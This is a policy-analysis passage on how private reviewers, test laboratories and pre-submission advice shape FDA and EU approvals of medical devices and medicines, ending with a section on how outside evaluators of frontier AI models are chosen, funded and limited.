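In 1997 Congress let American device companies use a private reviewer, whom they choose and pay, but it left the final decision with the FDA. Before a device goes on sale, the FDA therefore re-examines every file that a private reviewer has passed. It also publishes how often it disagrees with these reviewers. European authorities re-examine only a sample of notified bodies' files and don't publish comparable figures.

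### How the program works

Congress wanted to move simple reviews out of the FDA so that its staff could concentrate on complex devices, according to *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023). Private review is open only to devices that take the 510(k) route, which requires showing that they are equivalent to one already on sale, called a predicate. The law excludes class III devices, devices with no predicate, and anything that stays permanently in the body or keeps the patient alive. FDA guidance from 2020 lists further grounds for exclusion, such as a recent high-risk recall of the same type of device. Diagnostic ultrasound machines and surgical lasers are eligible, but a breast implant like PIP's would not be.

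The company picks a reviewer from the FDA's list. The reviewer checks that the device is eligible and the file is complete, then examines the evidence, and the company can fix gaps during the review. The reviewer then sends the FDA the file with a memo recommending that the agency either clear the device as "substantially equivalent" or refuse it. The FDA has 30 days to decide. If it needs more information, it puts the file on hold and sends its questions to the reviewer.

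Reviewers may not sell regulatory consulting, and they have to renew their recognition every three years.

The FDA checks the private reviewer's work as part of the process, but this check is supposed to be quick. Miller and colleagues call it "re-review" when FDA staff contact the manufacturer themselves and repeat the reviewer's work. In 2017 the FDA promised to end routine re-review. Citeline's *Third-Party Review* reported the next year that the agency expected that, within three years, almost all of these files would need no substantial re-review. In 2022 the FDA again promised to end routine re-review.

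Even a full re-review is a weaker check than the checks in Gujarat, where engineers measured the pollution again. FDA staff read the same file as the private reviewer, so a false test result in it could mislead both.

### What the second look has found

The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers October 2022 to March 2026. The table uses fiscal years, which begin in October.

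| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concluded submissions | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 | 233 |
| Reviewer recommended clearance | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 | 233 |
| FDA cleared the device | 64 | 60 | 51 | 28 | 203 |
| FDA refused the device | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Withdrawn, deleted or other | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |

The private reviewers recommended clearance every time. This could mean that they approved files without real scrutiny, but it could also be because a company whose reviewer is unconvinced can improve the file or withdraw before anything reaches the FDA. The agency's figures leave those cases out. Accelerated Device Approval Services (ADAS), a Florida reviewer that lost its recognition in 2021, told the FDA that it was common to let companies withdraw instead of receiving a negative recommendation.

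The FDA refused nine of the 212 devices it ruled on, so it agreed with the reviewers 96% of the time. That rate is almost useless as a measure of quality, because a reviewer that passed every file unread would have had the same rate with the same files. A better measure would be how many weak submissions the reviewers stopped or improved before the FDA ruled.

The nine refusals are still the most direct evidence in either system of a regulator overruling assessors that manufacturers chose and paid. The refused devices were not necessarily dangerous, since the FDA can refuse a device because its file lacks a test or relies on an unsuitable predicate. The FDA may also have missed some of the reviewers' mistakes. It also refuses some devices submitted to it directly, so the 4% refusal rate does not show that private reviewers do worse than FDA staff would have.

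The FDA names nine reviewers, but two of them, Regulatory Technology Services and Third Party Review Group, handled 226 of the 233 submissions. The FDA refused five of the first firm's 148 submissions and four of the second's 78, too few refusals to show that either firm is more lenient.

It is hard to tell how closely the FDA looks at the files. It made about one request for more information for every four submissions. But in the first half of fiscal 2026, it spent no more than a day on about a quarter of the files it concluded, and the median for Third Party Review Group's ten files was one day. Those files may have been excellent, but reviewers who came to expect approval within a day would have much less reason to worry about the FDA's own review.

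Miller and colleagues say that re-reviews became more common during the pandemic, but their figures are for the share of submissions still awaiting a decision. That share rose from zero in 2018–2020 to 8% in 2021 and 30% in 2022. The 2022 figure is misleading because it comes from a November 2021 report, when fiscal 2022 was less than two months old and many files had only just arrived. Re-reviews may well have increased, but these figures don't show by how much.

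The FDA also has to audit the reviewers. *Medical Devices*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, counted 25 periodic audits. It found that the FDA had set no deadline for finishing an audit or for telling the reviewer the result.

None of this shows what happened to the devices after they went on sale. Neither the FDA's performance report nor Miller and colleagues compare recalls of privately reviewed devices with recalls of similar devices that only the FDA reviewed, and the program may be too small for a useful comparison. Miller and colleagues cite a study of devices authorised between 2008 and 2017, in which 0.8% of those cleared through the 510(k) route had a recall of the most serious kind. At that rate, the 617 submissions that GAO counts for fiscal years 2018 to 2025 would lead to about five such recalls. If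 private review doubled the risk, there would be about ten, and chance could account for much of the difference.

### The reviewer who had never worked there

The FDA recognised ADAS in August 2018, less than two months after the firm applied. The application named Konrad Kobel as the firm's final reviewer and included a CV listing more than 30 years in the device industry. Kobel's signature then appeared on documents in 31 submissions.

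In March 2020 FDA staff found a Konrad Kobel with the same career and called him. He had never worked for ADAS. According to the FDA's *Notice of Intent to Withdraw Accreditation* (2021), the CV was an altered version of his own and the signatures were forged. ADAS replied that its own Konrad Kobel had convinced the firm of his identity but was too "offended" to provide proof. The FDA (2021) answered that pay stubs or tax forms would have been enough to show that a second Kobel existed. It withdrew the firm's recognition in August 2021, 17 months after the call.

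ADAS had also misled a client, Cryptych. From August 2019 it told Cryptych that the FDA was requesting more data about the company's NuroChek device, and in February 2020 it said that "the reviewer" advised withdrawing the application. The FDA had requested nothing, because ADAS did not send the agency the file until March 2020. ADAS blamed a misunderstanding, saying Cryptych used the term "FDA reviewers" for ADAS's own staff.

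This case is poor evidence that being paid by the client makes reviewers lenient. ADAS was asking Cryptych for more evidence, and both of the FDA's grounds for withdrawing recognition concerned dishonesty, not the safety of a device. The case does show a limit of the FDA's second look, since staff can judge a reviewer's reasoning from its memo but can't tell from it whether the person who signed it exists. They could have made the same telephone call in 2018, before recognising the firm.

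### Fabricated data from test laboratories

Device companies also hire outside laboratories to produce much of the evidence in their files. These laboratories test, for example, whether a device's materials poison cells or cause allergic reactions in animals. Even a company that applies directly to the FDA chooses and pays its laboratories, so an FDA reviewer with no financial tie to the applicant may still depend on results from a laboratory the applicant hired.

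In February 2024 the FDA warned that a growing number of laboratories were supplying data that were invented, copied from other submissions or otherwise unreliable, and it made device companies responsible for checking the data (FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024)). The warning singled out laboratories in China and India, according to RAPS's *FDA warns industry about potential data integrity*. Within weeks, the trade news site MedTech Dive reports, FDA staff inspected two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link and SDWH. They found that several animals in Mid-Link's tests had gained exactly the same weight. At SDWH, the study director could not match the raw data to the samples for certain studies (FDA's *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024)).

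By comparing reports, the FDA (2025) found that Mid-Link had reported identical or nearly identical cell-toxicity results from different dates. Different groups of guinea pigs in its allergy tests also had identical sets of starting weights. The FDA concluded that Mid-Link had copied or falsified data, and rejected all its studies until the company fixed the problem. It did the same with SDWH in May 2025.

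A third Chinese laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei, followed in June 2026. The FDA (2026) had found identical tissue results in several studies of material implanted in rabbits, and identical handwritten records in several toxicity reports. The test animals' weights also varied much less than those of healthy animals do. The mice in those toxicity tests all gained weight at every weighing, and the guinea pigs in the allergy tests gained weight at a nearly constant rate.

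A device company usually sees only its own report, which might look normal. The FDA could spot the copying because it received reports from many companies that used the same laboratory. A private reviewer with a few dozen files a year would have had much less to compare, and in the EU the files are divided among 51 notified bodies. This advantage comes from having a central regulator and has little to do with who pays it.

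However, comparison mostly catches crude fraud. A laboratory that invented new, plausible numbers for every study would be much harder to detect without visiting it or repeating the tests.

Inspections can uncover problems even when the laboratory expects them. The FDA told CCIC Huatongwei on 27 December 2024 that inspectors were coming, and they arrived on 6 January. Someone had modified all the study folders on the archivist's portable drive around the day before. The inspectors still found that nine guinea pig studies, under four study directors, shared six photocopied pages of records, including the technicians' signatures (FDA, *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd*, 2025). In studies of implanted materials, staff had reused observation sheets and changed only the week number and date. The templates for final reports already contained results and conclusions.

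The laboratory blamed some of the identical results on a pathologist who had since resigned, and said technicians recorded an animal as normal if they thought its symptoms were unrelated to the device. The FDA replied that the study director had also signed the pathology records, and that staff had to record symptoms whatever the cause.

The FDA's letters don't accuse device companies of asking for false data. An honest company could have chosen one of these laboratories because it was cheap or quick, much as some Gujarat factories paid less for audits than a proper one cost. But a laboratory that always reports clean results also suits a company that would rather not know about a problem. By rejecting everything a laboratory produces, including its genuine studies, the FDA gives both kinds of company a reason to choose more carefully. They can start with the FDA's list of laboratories accredited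 for device testing, which had 113 entries when Knobbe Martens' *FDA Accuses Third-Party Testing Labs of Falsifying Data* appeared.

The ban can't undo earlier decisions. MedTech Dive reported that in September 2024 the FDA was still working out how its findings at Mid-Link and SDWH affected past submissions. If the FDA cleared a device on copied data, the device may be harmless, but the test behind its clearance may never have taken place.

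### Should the program grow?

Miller and colleagues, whose affiliations include the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, want the FDA to send private reviewers much more work. They accept that poor reviews have often led to re-reviews, but think the program's small size is one cause. Reviewers with few files get little practice and struggle to keep good staff. Private reviewers also can't use the FDA's internal training or read most of its past reviews. Miller and colleagues would give them access to both and require a minimum share of some product types to go to private review. Sending private reviewers the overflow when the FDA is busy would also relieve its staff, who were badly overworked during the pandemic.

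The program's running costs support part of this argument. The FDA received about $8 million to run it for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, according to GAO. At recent volumes, that is more than $20,000 per submission. Some of the cost, such as overseeing reviewers, would probably rise more slowly than the number of submissions.

Critics, including Rathi, Ross and colleagues, point to the ADAS fraud, the low use of the program and the frequent re-reviews. They think the FDA repeats the work because the private reviews are not good enough to rely on. Miller and colleagues cite the 2022 article in which Rathi, Ross and colleagues make this case.

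Frequent re-review is ambiguous evidence for that view, because FDA staff take the blame if a cleared device hurts someone and so have a reason to recheck even good work. Better evidence would be how often a re-review finds a problem that the reviewer missed, but the published refusals give only a rough idea of this. The argument from experience is not well supported either. Regulatory Technology Services, the busiest reviewer, drew about 0.26 FDA requests for information per submission and Third Party Review Group drew about 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

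Some of Miller and colleagues' other proposals would bring back problems seen in Europe and Gujarat. They suggest publishing each reviewer's record so that reviewers can compete on speed and "clearance rates". Companies would then know which reviewer was most likely to clear a device, and each reviewer would have a reason to clear more of them. Miller and colleagues would also let reviewers sell consulting, with an internal barrier between the two businesses. By contrast, their proposal to make fees non-refundable would give a reviewer less reason to lower its standards, although the client could still take its next device elsewhere.

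Their most consequential idea is to make private reviews binding for some devices. Suppose a strict reviewer catches a defect 80% of the time and a lenient one 50%, and the FDA's second look catches 60% of the defects that either reviewer misses. Choosing the lenient reviewer then raises the chance that a defect gets through from 8% to 20%. If the private review is binding, there is no second look, and the same choice raises the chance from 20% to 50%. That is an increase of 30 percentage points instead of 12.

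The FDA could also expand private review without letting the manufacturer choose the reviewer. During the pandemic it contracted with outside reviewers itself to help with requests for emergency authorisation, as C&M Health Law's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (2025) describes. Those reviewers worked for the agency, so they had less reason to please the applicant. Miller and colleagues suggest something similar, that the FDA could direct certain devices to particular reviewers. If the FDA chose the reviewers, it would have less commercial influence to correct for when it rechecked their work.

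### Why so few companies use it

Private reviewers handled 9.3% of 510(k) submissions in 2008 and 2.4% in 2020, according to Miller and colleagues. By GAO's counts, the share was 1.9% in fiscal 2025, or 67 of more than 3,500 submissions. McCarty judged in *Third-party reviews of 510(k) applications trending nearly flat since 2018* (2022) that the program had made only a modest difference to the FDA's workload. The share among eligible devices must be higher, because these figures include many submissions that the law excludes from private review.

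A private review is worthwhile for a company only if it saves money or time. The company avoids the FDA's fee, which is only about $7,200 for a small business, but has to pay the reviewer. Private review is not clearly quicker. In fiscal 2025, a privately reviewed device took an average of 141 days from reaching the reviewer to the FDA's decision. Miller and colleagues give an average of 82 days for an ordinary 510(k), but that excludes the time the FDA spends waiting for the company's answers, whereas the 141 days include it. If the FDA repeats the reviewer's work, the company may gain nothing from the review it paid for.

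Low use also suggests that companies see limited value in a private reviewer that can only recommend. Manufacturers have much less reason to seek out a lenient reviewer if the FDA may still refuse the device. The FDA's review also makes an honest and competent private reviewer less useful, because the company must still satisfy the FDA. European manufacturers have no public regulator they can choose instead, so the steady demand for notified bodies doesn't show that manufacturers would prefer them to a public regulator.

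Private reviewers' lack of decision-making power can't explain the whole decline, because the FDA also had the final say in 2008, when their share of submissions was nearly four times as large. Repeated re-reviews and unreliable reviewers may have put companies off since then. Making private decisions binding would probably bring many companies back, including those that only want to avoid duplicated work, but the FDA would no longer check those decisions before the devices reached patients.

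## Does advice before submission improve the product or only the submission?

Companies rarely use a private reviewer, but they send the FDA thousands of requests a year for advice on what evidence to submit. The FDA doesn't face the commercial pressure that a notified body does, but a company may use its advice to improve the file without improving the device, and officials who helped to plan an application may be reluctant to refuse it.

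### What a company can ask the FDA

Device makers mainly get advice before submission through the Pre-Submission, a written request for feedback on a planned application under the FDA's Q-Submission Program. According to the FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025), the company describes the device, its intended use, its earlier dealings with the agency and the planned application, then asks specific questions. The FDA recommends at most four major topics and about ten questions, and estimates that a request takes 137 hours to prepare on average.

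Staff check within 15 days that the request is complete. The company can choose written answers alone or written answers followed by a meeting. The FDA aims to send the answers within 70 days, or at least five days before the meeting if that is earlier. The meeting normally lasts an hour, and the company should not expect staff to comment on new material it presents there. The company drafts the minutes within 15 days, and the FDA can correct them.

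Typical questions are whether a particular predicate is suitable, whether an animal model fits the device's purpose, or whether a trial will measure the right outcomes. But several of the FDA's sample questions are about doing less testing. One asks whether the agency agrees that a 510(k) probably won't need clinical data. In another, the company proposes testing only the largest model in a range of dialysers, the filters that clean kidney patients' blood. A third asks whether the company has good enough reasons to leave out cancer studies. If the omitted test would have found nothing, the FDA's agreement saves time, money and sometimes laboratory animals. If the test would have found a defect, the FDA's early agreement makes a false pass more likely.

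The FDA will not design a study, predict whether an application will succeed or review a company's data in advance. Despite the ban on reviewing data, a company can show a page of early results to explain why it chose a trial's main outcomes, and can ask how to interpret unclear preliminary results. But the ban still stops a company from repeatedly showing the FDA its full results until the staff are satisfied.

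Advice can continue after the company applies. If the FDA puts an application on hold and sends a letter listing its problems, the company can ask whether its plan for fixing them is adequate. If the company asks within 60 days of the letter, the FDA tries to reply within 21 days. Staff won't check a draft of the formal response, but they have seen the data by then, so their advice can be much more specific than advice given before submission.

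A company need not follow the FDA's advice, but if it takes another approach, its application should explain why. The FDA says it will change its advice only if the company changes its plans or important new issues arise, such as evidence of a new risk. Staff must then record the reason and get a manager's agreement. If a company has not started its study within a year, it should check that the advice still holds.

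This protects companies from building a trial around advice that the FDA later withdraws, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. If staff wrongly agree that a company can leave out a test, the advice does not guarantee approval, and staff can still raise questions once they see the whole application. But a reviewer who then asks for the test would be reversing the agency's advice and would have to explain what had changed.

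According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, companies sent the agency 3,383 requests for advice, called Pre-Submissions, in fiscal 2020. They sent 4,502 in fiscal 2025, more than the 4,151 510(k)s that year. The higher count doesn't mean that every applicant gets advice, because a company can send several requests about one device and may never apply.

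The FDA answered 99% of the fiscal 2024 requests for advice on time, but its goal for this work measures only punctuality. The agency negotiates such goals with industry, and the next agreements are due to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. The FDA hopes early advice will speed approval, among other benefits, but the average time to decide a 510(k) rose from 127 days for fiscal 2023 submissions to 139 days for fiscal 2024 submissions. Many other things affect that average, so the rise is not evidence that advice fails.

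Companies can also buy advice. The FDA lets a consultant handle a Pre-Submission for a company, and some consultants are former officials who know what reviewers look for. A consultant has no say in the decision, so private advice doesn't lead officials to judge their own work. But a consultant can read all the data and rehearse the application as many times as the client will pay for. The FDA's refusal to review data in advance therefore limits only the coaching its own staff give.

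### Better products or better files?

Advice before submission may improve the product, because the company learns about a weakness early and fixes it, or only the submission, because the company learns what reviewers find convincing. Suppose the FDA receives submissions for 80 sound products and 20 unsound ones, and passes 90% of the sound products and 20% of the unsound ones. Four unsound products then reach the market.

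The table shows what happens if coaching raises the pass rate of unsound products to 50%, repairs half of them, or does both, assuming that repaired products pass as often as other sound products.

| | Sound products approved | Unsound products approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Coaching improves only the submission | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Coaching improves only the product | 81 | 2 | 83 |
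| Coaching improves both | 81 | 5 | 86 |

When coaching improves both the product and the submission, patients get nine more sound products and one more unsound one. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how much harm an unsound product does. When half of the products that remain unsound pass, coaching would have to repair more than 60% of the unsound products to bring false passes below the original four.

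The total number of approvals rises in every case and is almost the same whether coaching improves only the submission or only the product. No one could tell from approval rates alone whether a program had more than doubled the number of false passes or halved it.

The example leaves out two other ways advice could help. A sound product can be refused because its maker wrote a poor application, and better paperwork would prevent that. If coaching raised the pass rate of sound products in the example from 90% to 95%, four more would reach patients. Advice can also improve the trial itself, making it more likely to detect a real benefit and less likely to make a useless product look good.

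If advice improves products, we would expect companies to change their designs or abandon weak products after receiving it, and advised products to cause fewer problems on the market. If it improves only submissions, we would expect approvals to rise while the products stay much the same, and experts who took no part in the advice to find more faults in approved products that received it than in those that did not.

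### What approval figures can show

The best-known figures come from medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates new medicines for the EU, gives companies scientific advice on how to design their trials. Regnstrom and colleagues (2010) and Hofer and colleagues (2015) both found an association between following this advice and getting approval. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019), the agency cites an analysis with a similar result. In that analysis, 15% of the companies that followed its advice failed to get approval, compared with 25% of applicants overall.

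The overall figure includes the companies that followed the advice, so the gap between them and everyone else must have been wider than ten points. If half of all applicants had followed it, for example, 35% of the rest would have failed.

Even a wide gap can't show which hypothesis is right. In the example above, 24% of submissions fail without coaching. With coaching, the failure rate is 18% if only the submission improves, 17% if only the product improves and 14% if both do. The EMA's figures are compatible with all three hypotheses.

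These results are also compatible with advice having no effect. Companies that follow advice may have more money, more experience or more confidence in their medicine. A company with a weak drug has a reason to ignore advice to run a demanding trial. The committee that adopts the advice also evaluates the application, so a trial that follows its advice is likely to meet its standards, even if those standards are poor.

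To tell whether advice improves the product or only the submission, researchers would need to know how products performed after approval. They could compare recalls of advised and unadvised devices, or have experts recheck both without knowing which had received advice. This is difficult for outsiders to do with American devices because the FDA generally keeps the existence of a Pre-Submission confidential. The FDA itself links a request to the later application only if the company mentions the request in its cover letter.

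During the pandemic, the FDA moved staff to COVID-19 work and closed some Pre-Submissions without giving feedback. If its choice of which to close depended on staff workload and not on the devices, it withheld advice almost at random. Comparing those devices with similar ones whose makers got feedback could help show whether advice improves the product. Some companies asked again later, which would make any difference harder to detect. Serious recalls are also so rare that the comparison might need a more common measure, such as malfunction reports.

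### Biogen and aducanumab

The FDA's work with Biogen on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an unusually well-documented case of advice that came too late to change the product. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent committee's interim analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. Two months later, at a conference, Biogen's head of research shared findings from the trials with the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, who suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data further together.

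*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, found that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, more than two a week. The true total is unknown because the FDA had no clear record of informal contacts.

Biogen completed its application in July 2020. That November the FDA asked a committee of outside experts for its opinion, and the agency and the company wrote the briefing document together. FDA staff guided Biogen on the company's sections and asked it to move a paragraph the agency had drafted into one of those sections. The FDA's statisticians had doubts about the inconsistent trial results, and the congressional staff concluded that the document did not adequately represent the disagreement. None of the 11 outside experts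 recommended approval.

In April 2021 a council of the FDA's own experts also responded unfavourably. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It chose the reduction of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. It had not asked the outside experts about using this route. The FDA had spent nine months considering the drug for ordinary approval, but it reviewed the drug for accelerated approval in three weeks and granted it on 7 June. The regulator made this switch, whereas ReGen had itself moved its knee implant to an easier route.

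Biogen's trials of aducanumab ended before the joint work began, so the advice could affect only the analysis, the argument and the choice of regulatory route, not the drug or the trial data. The case clearly fits the hypothesis that advice improves only the submission.

That does not prove the approval was a false pass. One of the two trials appeared to show a benefit, and patients had few other treatments, so the FDA had reason to re-examine the data before giving up on the drug. An internal FDA review found no evidence that the contacts before the application were inappropriate. Biogen quoted that finding in its reply to the congressional report, according to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*. But the review also concluded that the collaboration exceeded the norm in some respects and that the joint document was not appropriate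 when FDA offices disagreed.

Medicare, which had not helped Biogen prepare its application, was much less convinced. In April 2022 it limited coverage to patients in approved or government-supported studies. Biogen had estimated that annual sales could peak at $18 billion, but sales in 2021 were $3 million. As with the nerve stimulator for depression, Medicare had its own money at stake, so its decision can't settle whether the drug works.

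Months of joint work may have made the neuroscience office reluctant to refuse the drug. The order of events fits that explanation, but the office may have worked so closely with Biogen because it already believed in the drug. In either case, the strongest objections came from people outside the office. Any regulator that works alongside an applicant, including a government body that tests AI models jointly with their developers, needs someone who did not take part to review the result.

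The internal review recommended that the FDA use joint briefing documents only when the whole agency agreed on the data, and that it keep records of informal contacts with companies. The FDA was still putting the recommendations into practice in August 2022, according to the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. Without these records, outsiders can't judge whether advice went too far.

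### Should the adviser also be the judge?

The European Ombudsman investigates how EU institutions do their work. In July 2017 Emily O'Reilly, who then held the post, opened an inquiry into this question for medicines on her own initiative. The European Medicines Agency (2017) replied by letter that August, and its staff later met her team twice.

A working party of 24 experts drafts the agency's scientific advice, led by two of its members, called coordinators. The agency's main scientific committee then adopts the advice. When the company applies, the committee appoints two lead evaluators to assess the results and votes on whether to recommend approval. About a fifth of the working party's members also sit on the committee.

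In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, at least one of the lead evaluators had also been a coordinator for the same medicine. In one case each year, both lead evaluators had.

The agency told O'Reilly that this was justified because some areas of medicine have few qualified experts, and excluding any of them could harm public health. It said that groups, not individuals, adopt the advice and the final opinion, that it checks experts for conflicts of interest, and that its own staff don't do both jobs. It also said that its advice is not an early evaluation of trial data and binds neither side.

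Nearly all the national regulators and industry representatives who responded to the inquiry thought the safeguards were adequate. They added that using the same experts for advice and evaluation keeps the agency's demands consistent. This helps companies, which don't want to run a trial on one expert's advice and then have another reject it. But it also makes a mistake in the advice more likely to survive the evaluation.

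Many academics and civil society groups worried that experts would feel bound by their own advice, or fear for their reputations if they contradicted it. O'Reilly agreed that a person who has given advice may naturally be reluctant to take a different view later. The two lead evaluators write the draft reports that the committee discusses, so they influence the decision even though the whole committee makes it. But the agency showed her that the committee sometimes disagrees with them.

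In July 2019 O'Reilly closed the inquiry without identifying any medicine that the agency had wrongly recommended. She suggested that it separate advisers from evaluators as far as possible, take earlier advisory work into account when appointing evaluators, and publish its reasons whenever it had to use the same person for both roles. She also wanted at least one of the two lead evaluators to have had no prominent role in the advice. She asked the agency to publish a log of its contacts with each company and the experts involved, along with its assessment of the medicine.

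Requiring at least one new lead evaluator would sacrifice very little expertise. By the agency's figures, it would have changed only two evaluations in two years. Complete separation would have affected about one in ten, and would probably have been hardest in the fields with the fewest experts. The weaker rule seems a good compromise, because the new evaluator can bring a fresh view while the other remembers why the company designed the trial as it did.

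Public scrutiny could help too, but the content of the advice remains mostly confidential. Industry representatives argued that companies would stop asking for advice if competitors could read it before approval. That argument is weaker against publishing the advice after approval, which some consumer and academic groups wanted. Since January 2019, the agency's assessment reports have listed the topics on which companies received advice.

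In November 2019 the European Ombudsman's office announced that its inquiry had made the agency's assessments more transparent and objective, according to the case page for *Strategic inquiry into pre-submission activities organised by the European Medicines Agency* (2017). The office was judging its own work, and the agency's commitments are easier to verify than any effect on its decisions.

### Structured dialogue with notified bodies

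The EU restricts advice from notified bodies much more than advice from its medicines agency. A notified body may say so little before the manufacturer applies that most of the conversation happens afterwards, in planned discussions that regulators call structured dialogue. These cover the procedure, the legal requirements and any missing evidence. The ban on consultancy still applies, so the body may point out a gap but not say how to fill it.

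Questions about how much evidence is enough can blur that distinction. If the maker of a hip implant asks whether a two-year trial would be enough and the regulator says yes, the implant is unchanged, but the regulator has come close to promising to accept the result.

The strictness makes sense because a manufacturer that disliked an early answer could go to another notified body. The FDA can say more because companies have no other American regulator to ask.

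A notified body can discuss missing evidence freely only after the manufacturer has applied, and by then the manufacturer may have finished its trials. Dialogue at that stage can still lead to a better device or a new study, but rewriting the documents is usually the cheapest response. The rules therefore restrict advice most at the stage when it could improve the trial.

The EU partly solves this problem through Article 61 of its 2017 regulation, which lets the maker of a class III device ask an expert panel to review its plans for clinical studies before it starts them. The panel doesn't depend on the manufacturer for business, and the manufacturer can't later hold the notified body to the panel's opinion. But expert panels also check some of the notified bodies' reports on high-risk devices. Unless different experts do the two jobs, the overlap that worried the Ombudsman could occur here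 too.

### The cost of too little advice

Drug companies have an obvious interest in early advice, and their European trade association, EFPIA, calls it essential in *Early, transparent dialogue between regulators and the companies developing new medicines* (2017). In *Shedding Light on EMA Interactions with Companies Before a Medicine Gets Approved* (2019), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) also accepts that early advice is useful, especially to non-profit developers, but warns that it may bias the later decision.

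The strongest argument for early advice is that bad trials harm patients. The EMA told the Ombudsman that its advice reduces the risk of exposing people to useless trials. Participants accept side effects, extra hospital visits and sometimes a placebo, partly so that doctors will learn something. If the trial is too small or measures the wrong outcome, they do so for nothing.

Suppose a company tests an effective treatment on 300 patients, which gives it only an even chance of detecting the benefit. By a standard statistical formula, it would need about 820 patients for a 90% chance. If the company learns this only after the first trial has failed, it must start again, and 1,120 people will have taken part instead of 820. It may also run out of money or wrongly conclude that the treatment doesn't work. A count of refusals would not include any of these losses.

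Small companies and universities probably gain most from this advice, since they have less experience of what regulators want and less money for a second trial. Banning all early contact would hurt them more than it would hurt large companies, which can hire former officials as consultants.

This argument applies mainly to advice given before a trial starts. At that point nobody has results to present favourably, and the company can still change the trial. The FDA says its feedback is most effective before testing begins. Once the company has results, further advice can do little for the patients who took part, and the company has more room to improve its case without improving the evidence.

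Early advice can go wrong if the adviser accepts too easy a test. A company might propose to measure plaques in the brain instead of memory, or to follow patients for six months when the implant will stay in the body for 20 years. If the adviser agrees, the company may run an excellent trial that measures the wrong thing. Evaluators who took no part in that conversation are more likely to notice the problem, but this helps only if the regulator leaves them free to say so.

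## How are outside evaluators of frontier AI chosen, paid and limited today?

AI developers choose their outside evaluators, much as European device manufacturers choose their notified bodies. They also discuss tests and findings with those evaluators before releasing a model, as American device companies consult the FDA before they apply. But an AI evaluator usually can't stop a release. Some of the best-known evaluators refuse developers' money, though they still need access to the developers' models, records and staff.

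### Who does the testing?

The market for outside evaluation of frontier AI is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* identifies a few specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the most prominent private evaluators, is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and studies whether developers could lose control of them. Foundations, individuals and the British AISI fund it, and it earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It has not taken funding from AI companies and refuses donations from the employees of frontier developers. It reports raising around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

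METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt both. The amounts can be large. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves used a METR access key for three weeks and consumed credits that would have cost about $600,000, which an unnamed developer had supplied free.

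Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has similar terms for a six-week assessment at OpenAI that starts in December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the lab nor its staff will accept payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace.

Other evaluators are commercial. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that the fee for one assessment can hardly matter to it. But it also advises businesses on adopting AI, and good relations with developers may be worth far more. That would be a milder version of Arthur Andersen's conflict at Enron.

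Taxpayers fund the government institutes, AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US, so neither depends on developers for income, though both depend on them for access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that CAISI has tested models before release and set up voluntary agreements with developers.

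Developers decide whether to invite outside evaluators, except where some laws and codes have begun to impose duties. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three developers' safety policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, explains why they want this discretion. The Forum says that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. It therefore wants developers to bring in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", particularly when a model is close to a dangerous level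 of ability.

These reasons are plausible, but the developer itself judges how close the model is, mostly from its own tests. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer may see no need for an outside evaluator who could have found it.

### How much of the testing is external?

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 75 public system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. It traces each evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. That leaves about 166 external evaluations, or roughly two per card.

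The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Funding for the outside evaluations came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

Concentrated funding does not necessarily make evaluators lenient. A foundation gains nothing when a model passes, so its grants don't give evaluators the reason for leniency that device makers' fees give notified bodies. A foundation that worries about AI risk might even make the evaluators it funds a little too ready to find danger. But an evaluator with only one or two large funders could shrink quickly if one lost interest.

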